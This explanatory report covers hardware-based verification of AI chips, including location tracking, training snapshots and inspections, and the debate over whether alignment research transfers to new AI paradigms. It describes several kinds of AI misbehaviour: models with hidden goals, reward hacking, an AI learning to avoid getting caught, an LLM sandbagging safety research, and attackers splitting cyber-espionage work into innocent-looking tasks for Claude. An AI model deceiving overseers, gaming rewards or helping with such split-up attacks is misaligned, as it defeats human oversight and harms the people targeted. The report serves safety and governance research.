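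NVIDIA's location software supports Foster's account. It uses the security features already in NVIDIA's GPUs and can indicate which country a chip is in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to use its tracking tool, Fleet Intelligence. The tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, a small share of the millions that NVIDIA has sold.

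The bill would suit unusual hardware fairly well, because its definition of a security mechanism includes software, firmware, hardware and physical measures, even periodic inspections. Rehman objects that an owner could prepare for a scheduled inspection, so inspectors should come at random or with very little notice. The bill's coverage is a bigger problem for new hardware. As introduced, the bill takes its list of covered chips from the export rules, so it would not cover an analog chip that falls outside those rules.

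In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose a more ambitious design that has not been built. A separate "guarantee processor" would check how an AI chip is used, and both would be sealed in a tamper-resistant enclosure. In one version, all data entering or leaving the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor. That arrangement could also guard an analog chip, but the guarantee processor might still have to repeat some of the chip's work to determine what the chip had computed.

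### Limiting the links between chips

Large training runs use thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A regulator could therefore keep a chip out of large clusters while still allowing it to do ordinary work, either by capping the speed of its links or by letting it exchange data only with approved partners. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) lists encrypted clusters as one option.

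Suppose several sites each train a copy of a model with 10 billion parameters and share their updates after every step. At two bytes per parameter, an update is 20 gigabytes. The table shows roughly how long it takes to send one.

| Link | Speed | Time per update |
|---|---|---|
| Between H100s | 900 GB/s | 0.02 seconds |
| RTX 4090, a gaming GPU | 64 GB/s | 0.3 seconds |
| Fast internet connection | 1 GB/s | 20 seconds |

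Waiting 20 seconds at every step would make training impractically slow. But in 2023, Google DeepMind researchers described DiLoCo, a method in which each site trains alone for hundreds of steps before sharing an update. With 500 steps between updates, the internet connection would add only 0.04 seconds per step. In 2024, the startup Prime Intellect used a version of this method to train a 10-billion-parameter model on machines on three continents. By the $6ND$ rule, the run used about $6 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, less than a hundredth of the European threshold, so it doesn't show that the method would work for a leading model.

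Limits on the links between chips also depend on a model needing more than one chip. Taalas's hard-wired chip, the HC1, holds an entire small model, and an analog chip needs to exchange little besides activations. A limit that severely slows a cluster of GPUs could have almost no effect on either chip.

### Storing snapshots and repeating part of the training

Shavit proposes a way to check what a developer trained, without the developer having to reveal its data or its model. It works as follows:

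1. At random moments, firmware pauses a chip, copies the weights in its memory to storage, and records a hash of the copy.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of the training run, including its data, settings and regular checkpoints of the weights.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect the hashes.
4. The developer supplies the transcript that led to each hash, inside a computer cluster that both sides trust.
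5. The inspectors choose a few segments of the transcript and train from one checkpoint to the next to see if they get the same weights.

If the developer's checkpoint is $W$ and the repeated segment gives $W'$, the inspectors accept the segment when

$$\lVert W - W' \rVert < \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small tolerance for hardware noise.

Inspectors wouldn't need to visit every chip. Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s and secretly uses 4,030 of them for a year, enough for about $1.3 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP at full speed. A randomly chosen chip has a 4.03% chance of having taken part. If 95% of the chips involved hold an incriminating snapshot, each inspection has about a 3.8% chance of success. After 60 inspections, the chance of having found at least one is

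$$1 - (1 - 0.038)^{60} \approx 0.90.$$

Finding a secret run of about $10^{25}$ FLOP anywhere in the world would be much harder. Shavit estimates that it would take 232,000 inspections a year if there were 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. That would require about 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

This scheme needs more from the hardware than a location check does. Firmware must find the weights in memory and read them, and their location varies from one training program to another. The trusted cluster must also reproduce the original calculation closely. Researchers have found ways to cheat the version of the repetition test that Shavit's proposal is based on, so the scheme would need further work even on GPUs.

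### Why identical runs differ

Even digital chips don't always repeat a calculation exactly, because the order of additions affects rounding. In one common sixteen-bit format, the number after 2,048 is 2,050. A chip that adds 1 to 2,048 rounds the result back to 2,048, so

$$(2048 + 1) + 1 = 2048, \qquad 2048 + (1 + 1) = 2050.$$

GPUs can add the same numbers in a different order depending on factors such as how many users' requests they are handling at once, which changes how the results are rounded. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the same prompt 1,000 times, with settings that should always have produced the same answer. The model gave 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Fixing the order of the arithmetic made all 1,000 answers identical, but it also slows the model, and a different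 type of chip may still round differently.

Other methods accept small differences. In TOPLOC, which Prime Intellect's researchers proposed in 2025, the company running a model saves a compact summary of its activations, and a verifier compares that summary with a second run. DiFR, by Adam Karvonen and colleagues (2025), compares a model's tokens with those a trusted copy would choose using the same random numbers. It could reliably detect from about 300 tokens whether a company had secretly replaced a model with a cheaper 4-bit version.

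Analog noise makes both kinds of check harder. A DiFR test strict enough to catch a 4-bit substitute might also reject an analog chip that runs the correct model but stores each weight at one of 16 levels. Loosening the test would let that chip pass, but could also let the substitute through.

Analog noise would weaken training checks more, because errors build up from step to step. Suppose two honest runs of a training segment on digital chips end 0.01 apart on some scale, and a faked segment ends 1 away from the true result. A tolerance of 0.1 would separate them. If analog noise pushed honest runs 1 apart, no tolerance would accept the honest segment and reject the fake. Inspectors could average many runs to cancel their own noise, but the developer's checkpoint would still contain the noise from its single run. They might detect a consistent pattern of cheating across many segments, but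 nobody has shown this for a large model trained on analog chips.

### TPUs, wafers and hard-wired models

The table shows which features depend on GPU-like hardware.

| Mechanism | What it needs from the chip | Which chips could provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Location by delay | A protected key and a network connection | Any chip with a small digital controller |
| Attestation | A protected key and control over start-up | Any such chip, though on analog chips it covers only the file of weights |
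| Usage licence | The same, plus a protected clock or counter | Any such chip |
| Link limits | A need for fast links in a large cluster | Mainly GPUs and similar chips used for training |
| Snapshots and repetition | Readable weights and repeatable arithmetic | Digital chips that can train |

Google's TPUs, digital chips built for matrix multiplication, are the best evidence that these features aren't limited to GPUs. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia GPU tracking tech proposed by US lawmakers in smuggling crackdown* cites a Reuters report in which two sources said that Google's parent, Alphabet, uses a similar method to track TPUs across its data centres. Shavit notes that Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and AMD have agreed to adopt Caliptra, an open design for the part of a chip that protects its keys and checks its firmware. But Alphabet was tracking its own chips to prevent theft, while a government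 would need a system that also worked when the chips' owner wanted to cheat.

Cerebras makes each of its processors from a whole wafer of silicon. Much of the traffic that would pass between GPUs stays inside the wafer, so a limit on external links would restrict it less than it would restrict GPUs. When Cerebras trains a large model, it can keep the weights in separate memory units and send them to the wafer one layer at a time. A snapshot system would have to read those units, since the wafer might hold only one layer. There is little public evidence of location or licence features on wafer-scale chips, but Shavit suggests that any chip without its own security hardware could be permanently attached to a host processor that has some.

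A chip with its model fixed in silicon, such as the HC1, makes some checks unnecessary. It can't train a new model, so inspectors don't need to look for training runs, and nobody can quietly replace the tested weights. However, the HC1 accepts small add-on modules called adapters. Developers could use these to improve the model's refusals, but a customer could use them to remove the refusals. A security processor that accepted only signed adapters would prevent customers from doing this.

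A dangerous fault would be much harder to fix in a model hard-wired into a chip than in one running on GPUs. A developer can send new weights to 10,000 GPUs over the internet, but it can correct a hard-wired model only with an adapter or an external filter. If those weren't enough, the developer would have to replace the chips. An expiring licence would help with a recall, because chips that owners failed to return would eventually stop working. Without one, an offline chip could keep running the faulty model for as long as the hardware lasted.

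### Few factories and few sites

These security features are of limited use if people can get capable chips without them. Shavit's plan relies on a register of every AI chip and its owner, starting at the factory. In 2023, fewer than two dozen facilities worldwide could make chips with features of 14 nanometres or smaller, the kind used for efficient AI training. The buyers are also easy to find, because these chips are expensive and need a lot of power and cooling, so most go to data centres.

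Even if more companies designed chips, they might use the same factories. The Taiwanese company TSMC, which makes NVIDIA's GPUs, also manufactures Taalas's HC1, so a regulator could still count the HC1s as they left the factory.

Older factories are a greater risk to the register. A digital chip made with older methods uses more energy for the same work, which discourages anyone from training a large model on it. Analog chips made with those methods might lose less efficiency, because much of it comes from computing where the weights are stored. Some also come from different supply chains. Regulators who watched only the factories for advanced processors would miss IBM and Micron's analog chip, for instance, because it is made of flash memory. No analog chip can train a large model yet, so for now the gap in the register mostly concerns running models.

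Weaker chips wouldn't by themselves require more inspections. If every chip were a tenth as fast, a secret training run would need ten times as many, but the world would also need ten times as many to have the same total computing power, so a randomly chosen chip would be just as likely to have taken part in the run. The danger is that many of the chips would never be registered.

Low-bandwidth training would also weaken the plan by making unregistered gaming GPUs more useful. Shavit's inspections would still work if a developer spread a training run across several data centres, as long as it used registered chips. For runs on gaming GPUs, Shavit suggests that regulators could look for the data centres or control the high-capacity network switches that connect the chips.

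### Checks from outside the chip

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 RAND report by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, finds six largely independent ways for countries to check each other's compliance with AI agreements. Only one relies on security features inside the chips. Two use separate monitoring devices, and the other three rely on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced a determined attacker.

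Power use is hard to hide at today's scale. Ten thousand H100s draw about 7 megawatts at full load, before cooling. But checking power use would become less useful as chips became more efficient, as would legal limits on training energy.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes recording the network traffic that enters and leaves a cluster, which a verifier could compare with what the owner says the cluster did. Recording the traffic doesn't depend on the type of chip, but confirming that a particular model produced it may require repeating the computation, which is difficult on analog hardware because of noise. The method also doesn't cover undeclared clusters.

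Avellar and Grunewald rate on-site inspections as highly effective but invasive, and video inspections as less reliable because an owner could stage or fake them. Shipping records get the lowest rating because they are easy to forge. They also suggest telling owners at short notice to send back randomly chosen chips. An owner who had smuggled a chip abroad would have trouble returning it in time, and the method would work as well for analog chips as for GPUs.

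Inspectors should also check that the equipment works, because the dummy servers in the Super Micro case allegedly had convincing labels. For a GPU, they could run a standard calculation and compare its speed and result with known values. For an analog chip, they would need a test that allows for the chip's normal errors, and a record of which chips the owner was supposed to have. Regulators could start that record now, while analog AI chips are still few and mostly in laboratories.

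## The dispute over whether safety research carries over to new kinds of AI

Nearly all the unusual language models described so far, including the recurrent, diffusion and spiking ones, first learned from huge amounts of human writing. Some researchers expect the first AI able to take control away from people to learn in a very different way. They disagree about how useful today's safety research would be then.

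### The case that most of it carries over

Tim Hua makes the most detailed case for optimism in *Could LLM alignment research reduce x-risk...*, a post on the Alignment Forum. Hua defines large language models (LLMs) by how developers train them. An LLM first learns from a lot of data about the world, and developers then refine it, for example with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts. By this definition, Mamba, LLaDA and even Coconut are LLMs. A system that relies mainly on explicit symbolic rules would not be one, and neither would an AI that learned to pursue goals before it knew much about the world.

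Hua expects tests of behaviour to work on such systems without modification, because a tester needs only the outputs. That is slightly too optimistic, since even a diffusion model can seem unable to do arithmetic if the tester picks the wrong settings. But adjusting a test takes little work compared with inventing a new one.

Researchers could also repeat many experiments on a new kind of AI. In one experiment, they train a model to have a hidden goal, and other teams try to discover it. In another, they give a model programming tasks with loopholes and study how it behaves after learning to exploit them. They could repeat both, perhaps with the same tasks, as long as they could train the new AI to do specific things.

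Hua was most hopeful about interpretability methods that break a model's activity into many parts, with only a few active at once, as sparse autoencoders do. An AI with broad knowledge needs only a little of it for any one task, however it works inside, and a few active parts are easier to study than thousands. Hua had no principled reason to expect steering to transfer, although Paulo and colleagues found that it worked on recurrent models.

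Hua accepts that research on written reasoning would transfer badly to an AI that doesn't write out its reasoning. A more basic worry is that a new kind of AI might generalise differently. For example, a questionnaire that reliably identifies LLMs that flatter users might predict nothing about another system's behaviour.

### Do different AIs learn the same concepts?

Much of the optimism about interpretability depends on the natural representation hypothesis, which holds that different AIs trained on the same world represent it in similar ways. If this is right, researchers could translate a new system's activations into concepts they already know how to find in LLMs.

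John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, has developed a related idea called the natural abstraction hypothesis, the subject of a 2022 episode of the podcast AXRP. It starts from the observation that most details of a thing make no difference to anything far away. A box of gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but someone predicting its effect on the rest of the room needs little more than its temperature and pressure. If $X$ is the full state of the gas and $Y$ is something distant, a good summary $f(X)$ satisfies

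$$P(Y \mid X) = P(Y \mid f(X)).$$

Any learner that has to predict $Y$ has a reason to find $f(X)$, whether it is a person, a transformer or something new.

Some of the best evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, who compared 78 vision models that differed in architecture, training method and data. The more capable models represented images more similarly. The paper also compared vision models with language models, using pictures and their captions. For each item, it listed the ten others that each model treated as most similar, then measured how much the two models' lists overlapped. The overlap grew as the language models improved, but reached only about 0.16, where 1 would mean identical lists. Chance would give about 0.01 with 1,000 items, so the overlap was far above chance, but most entries still differed.

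In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated text vectors from one model to another without any matching pairs to learn from. The translations were often very close to the real vectors, with a similarity of up to 0.92 out of 1. However, all their models were transformers, so the result is weak evidence about other architectures.

Fabian Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores by chance. After they corrected for this, much of the apparent similarity in the overall arrangement of concepts disappeared, but similarity in which items are close neighbours remained. The comparison of Mamba and Pythia features lacked this kind of chance baseline.

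Evidence from systems that never learned from people is more relevant to a change of training method. AlphaZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, learned chess only by playing against itself, and its network is not a transformer. In 2022, Thomas McGrath and colleagues used simple probes to find many human chess concepts in its activations. Lisa Schut and colleagues later found ideas in AlphaZero that were missing from human games, and taught some of them to four grandmasters. Ordinary probes therefore worked on a very different system, but searching only for human concepts would have missed part of what it had learned. Chess is also an easy case, because its rules force every good player to notice many of the same things.

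Networks that behave identically can have very different internals. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) compared small networks that produced the same picture, such as a skull. One network had evolved as people repeatedly chose images they liked, and the other had learned the picture by gradient descent, the usual training method. Changing a single weight in the evolved network could open and close the skull's mouth, while similar changes to the trained network distorted the picture in ways that had no clear meaning. Each network drew only one image, so the result is weak evidence about large models.

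The evidence supports looking for familiar concepts in a new system, but not assuming that all its concepts will be familiar. Even a perfect match wouldn't reveal the system's goals, because two AIs could represent "deception" identically while only one was inclined to deceive.

### Work on the wrong part of the problem

Wentworth doubts that most current research will last, although optimists rely on an idea close to his own. In *So You Want to Make Marginal Progress*, he imagines friends planning a drive from San Francisco to Los Angeles. One works out a route between two towns on the coast, which becomes useless when another decides to take the inland highway. A third notices that only two easy passes cross the mountains near Los Angeles and plans a route from each, which helps whichever road they choose.

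Wentworth argues that small contributions will probably be worthless unless they fit a solution nobody has found yet. Chain-of-thought monitoring depends on AI systems reasoning in one particular way, so it would fit only some solutions. A secure place to run dangerous tests would probably fit more of them.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that many fields advance through small improvements that work well together. Developers can improve a model's data, attention and training method separately, and even a larger change such as Mamba keeps most of the older parts. Wentworth replied that this approach works in deep learning because somebody has already solved the field's central problem, whereas nobody has yet solved the central problem of aligning a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people).

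They disagree more about when a shift will happen than about whether it will. Greenblatt thinks AIs built with current methods might take over the research before anyone needs a new paradigm. He thinks careful use of those methods could reduce the risk of handing control to a superintelligence to "perhaps 25%". Wentworth finds it hard to name any current technique that would work on a system so much more capable. He expects AIs to produce alignment research that looks good but fails after the next shift, unless people understand the problem well enough to notice.

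Wentworth doesn't think his own idea is the finished answer either. According to a recollection in *Does your paradigm beget new, good, paradigms?*, he once guessed that the right paradigm for alignment was about three steps away.

His argument is strongest when nobody can say what the next system will look like. Someone replying to his post accepts that preparing for a particular route would make sense if people could give it a 65% chance. The hybrid and looped models already in use give safety researchers at least some such routes.

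### Goals that come from rewards

Steven Byrnes, a researcher at the Astera Institute, has a more specific worry. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), he predicts a shift to "brain-like AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence that learns with the same kinds of algorithm as the brain. It would not depend on spiking chips and could run on an ordinary GPU.

An LLM learns by imitation during pretraining. Seeing a word in a certain context makes the model more likely to produce that word, so it picks up human habits and manners along with human knowledge. Byrnes argues that people learn differently. Someone who sees a man queueing for ice cream learns where to get ice cream, but joins the queue only if they want some. A brain-like AI would likewise use human behaviour as information, and its goals would come from a reward function written by its programmers.

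Byrnes thinks nobody yet knows how to write a reward function that would make such an AI care about people. It might learn to avoid getting caught instead of avoiding harm, and its good behaviour would then be poor evidence of good intentions. He thinks the friendliness of current LLMs is real evidence about LLMs, but not about this other kind of system.

He illustrates how much of LLMs' ability comes from imitation with invented probabilities of a model producing a difficult mathematical proof: $10^{-50}$ for an untrained model, 0.1% for a pretrained one, and 30% for a fully trained one. Getting from $10^{-50}$ to 0.1% takes about 156 doublings, and getting from there to 30% takes about 8, so pretraining accounts for about 95% of the doublings. But most of those doublings go into learning to write sensible mathematics at all, and they don't measure how much the last 5% influences a model's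 goals.

That influence may be growing. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, attribute major recent gains to developers using more computation for reinforcement learning. Byrnes argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL* (2026) that what models learn from reinforcement learning still derives from pretraining. One reply points out that nobody knows how quickly further reinforcement learning would dilute a model's good behaviour. If it does so quickly, the problem Byrnes describes could arise in ordinary transformers, and developers would not have a change of architecture as a warning.

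Most compute laws and chip controls would also fail in Byrnes's scenario. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he guesses that brain-like AI could reach human level with a thousandth of the computation used to train LLMs in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training computation is about $2 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, or 1/500 of the European threshold. A few gaming GPUs might be enough, and no register of data-centre chips would include them. The guess depends on Byrnes's view of what the brain computes, and nobody has built such a system.

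### Could current models oversee later ones?

Hua's other main argument is that LLMs will help build whatever replaces them. A trustworthy LLM could write the new system's safety tests, monitor its actions and investigate suspicious ones, even if the two systems work differently inside.

*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* extends the idea to several generations of AI, each aligning a successor only slightly more capable than itself. Small steps make each task easier, but the overall risk of failure grows with the number of steps. If each step independently had a 95% chance of success, ten in a row would succeed only about 60% of the time.

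Byrnes objects that a weaker AI couldn't check a stronger one that keeps learning. Suppose the stronger AI has spent six months planning a company. Its next decision depends on everything it has learned, so a supervisor that checks one decision in a thousand can't tell whether the one it checks is sensible. This is a good argument against occasional checks, but a supervisor that followed the project from the start would know much more. Byrnes expects, though, that learning the same new ideas could change that supervisor's own motives.

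An AI system can be dangerous even if the LLMs it uses are well-behaved. *Will LLM alignment scale to general AI alignment?* (2025) gives the example of attackers who got Anthropic's Claude to help with cyber espionage by dividing the work into tasks that looked innocent. A dangerous new AI could use trustworthy LLMs in the same way.

The plan also depends on LLMs doing their best on safety research, where poor work is hard to spot. Hua adds that the LLMs must not overconfidently claim to have aligned a successor. An LLM that did careless work, deliberately or not, could leave flaws in the tests and monitors meant for the new system. Developers could still use LLMs as overseers, but they would have to check the quality of the LLMs' help before relying on it.

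### How soon might a shift come?

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander estimates how soon the next major advance in AI might arrive. He uses Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that whatever has lasted a given time will probably last about as long again. Transformers appeared nine years ago, so he expects the next advance on that scale in about nine years, with a 25% chance of it within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, which he dates to 2010, he expects a wait of about sixteen years, with a 25% chance of it within five.

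The rule follows from assuming that today is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two advances. If $t$ years of the gap have passed, the chance of waiting at least $x$ more is

$$P(\text{wait} \ge x) = \frac{t}{t+x}.$$

With $t = 9$, the chance of waiting at least three more years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of an earlier advance is 25%. The chance of waiting at least 81 more years is 10%.

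Alexander's own list of discoveries shows how rough the rule is. It includes the multi-layer perceptron in 1967, deep learning in 2010 and the transformer in 2017. In 1976, the rule would have predicted a nine-year wait for the next advance, but deep learning took 34 years. In 2013, it would have predicted a three-year wait, and the transformer took four.

Other simple methods give lower odds. If advances arrive at a constant average rate, two advances in the 59 years since 1967 imply a 10% chance of another in the next three years. One in the 16 years since deep learning began implies 17%. Alexander expects a faster pace than Lindy's law predicts because far more people now work on AI, and AI is starting to help. But he also says that companies won't risk a new paradigm while larger LLMs keep improving, which could delay its adoption even after it is invented. Roughly 10 to 25% over three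 years is a reasonable starting estimate, and high enough to justify preparation.

An advance on this scale wouldn't necessarily break safety tools. For example, Alexander's list also includes chain-of-thought reasoning in 2024, which gave monitoring tools a new kind of text to check.

Several prominent researchers are trying to change how AI is built. Yann LeCun said in January 2025 that the current paradigm had perhaps three to five years left, and has since left Meta to found AMI Labs, which works on models that learn how the physical world behaves. David Silver, who led DeepMind's AlphaGo work, has founded a company to build AI that learns from its own experience. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, objects that LLMs depend on a finite supply of human text and search too little for new knowledge, according to the blog youngju.dev (2026). Silver's and Sutton's approaches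 are closer to what Byrnes fears than a new kind of attention layer would be.

Byrnes said in 2025 that the next paradigm was probably 5 to 25 years away. He estimated that over 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect LLMs to develop continuously into superintelligence, or at least plan as if they will.

Recent progress supports that majority's view. Byrnes expected LLMs to remain everyday research aids, but they can now complete programming tasks that would take a person many hours. By the time of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff*, in early 2026, he had stopped saying that LLMs would "plateau", and he admitted that their power had somewhat surprised him. He still thinks they will never match people at some things, particularly work far from anything in their training data.

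If LLMs are easier to make safe than their rivals, it matters which kind of AI reaches superintelligence first. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* concludes that improving LLMs could therefore reduce the danger. Suppose the risk of disaster is 20% with LLMs and 80% with anything else. Raising the chance that LLMs get there first from 50% to 60% would cut the total risk from 50% to 44%. But faster progress would leave less time for safety research, which could raise both the 20% and the 80%. Better LLMs might also invent a rival paradigm sooner.

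### What would change people's minds

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new paradigm. Hua's definition depends on training, Alexander's on how recently two designs shared a common ancestor, and Byrnes's on where an AI's goals come from. Success with Mamba or DiffusionGemma is good evidence that tools can survive a new architecture, but almost no evidence about Byrnes's scenario, because those models still learned from human text.

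Behaviour tests may still run on a very different AI but give misleading results. The Go program KataGo plays at a superhuman level in ordinary games, yet Tony Wang and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent that beat it more than 97% of the time with a strategy that would fail against a decent amateur. Thousands of normal games would not have revealed this weakness. A safety test could miss an unfamiliar flaw in the same way, even if the AI wasn't trying to hide anything.

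Safety researchers may also have little time to adapt. Byrnes thinks the next paradigm could go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in two years or less. Researchers had tested steering and probes on Mamba by the year after its release, but large hybrids still seem to lack some of those tests. AI assistants should speed up such work. An unidentified writer argues in a reply to Byrnes that weak versions of a new paradigm would come first and that developers would combine them with LLMs, which would give safety researchers more time.

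| Point of dispute | Evidence that would favour transfer | Evidence that would favour the sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| What the next paradigm is | LLMs found and run large companies without human help, which Byrnes says they never will | An AI that never imitated people does valuable intellectual work that LLMs can't |
| Whether behaviour tests stay valid | Tests predict how AIs trained only on rewards behave in new situations | Such AIs pass the tests, then misbehave when they have a better chance of success |
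| Whether there is time to adapt | New methods improve over several years as parts of LLM systems | An obscure system reaches expert level within months |

Waiting for evidence of how fast a shift would happen would be a mistake, because a sudden shift would leave no time to act on that evidence. Researchers can start checking now whether behaviour tests would remain valid, by training small agents only on rewards, giving some of them a hidden goal, and seeing whether the tests and probes developed for LLMs can find it.
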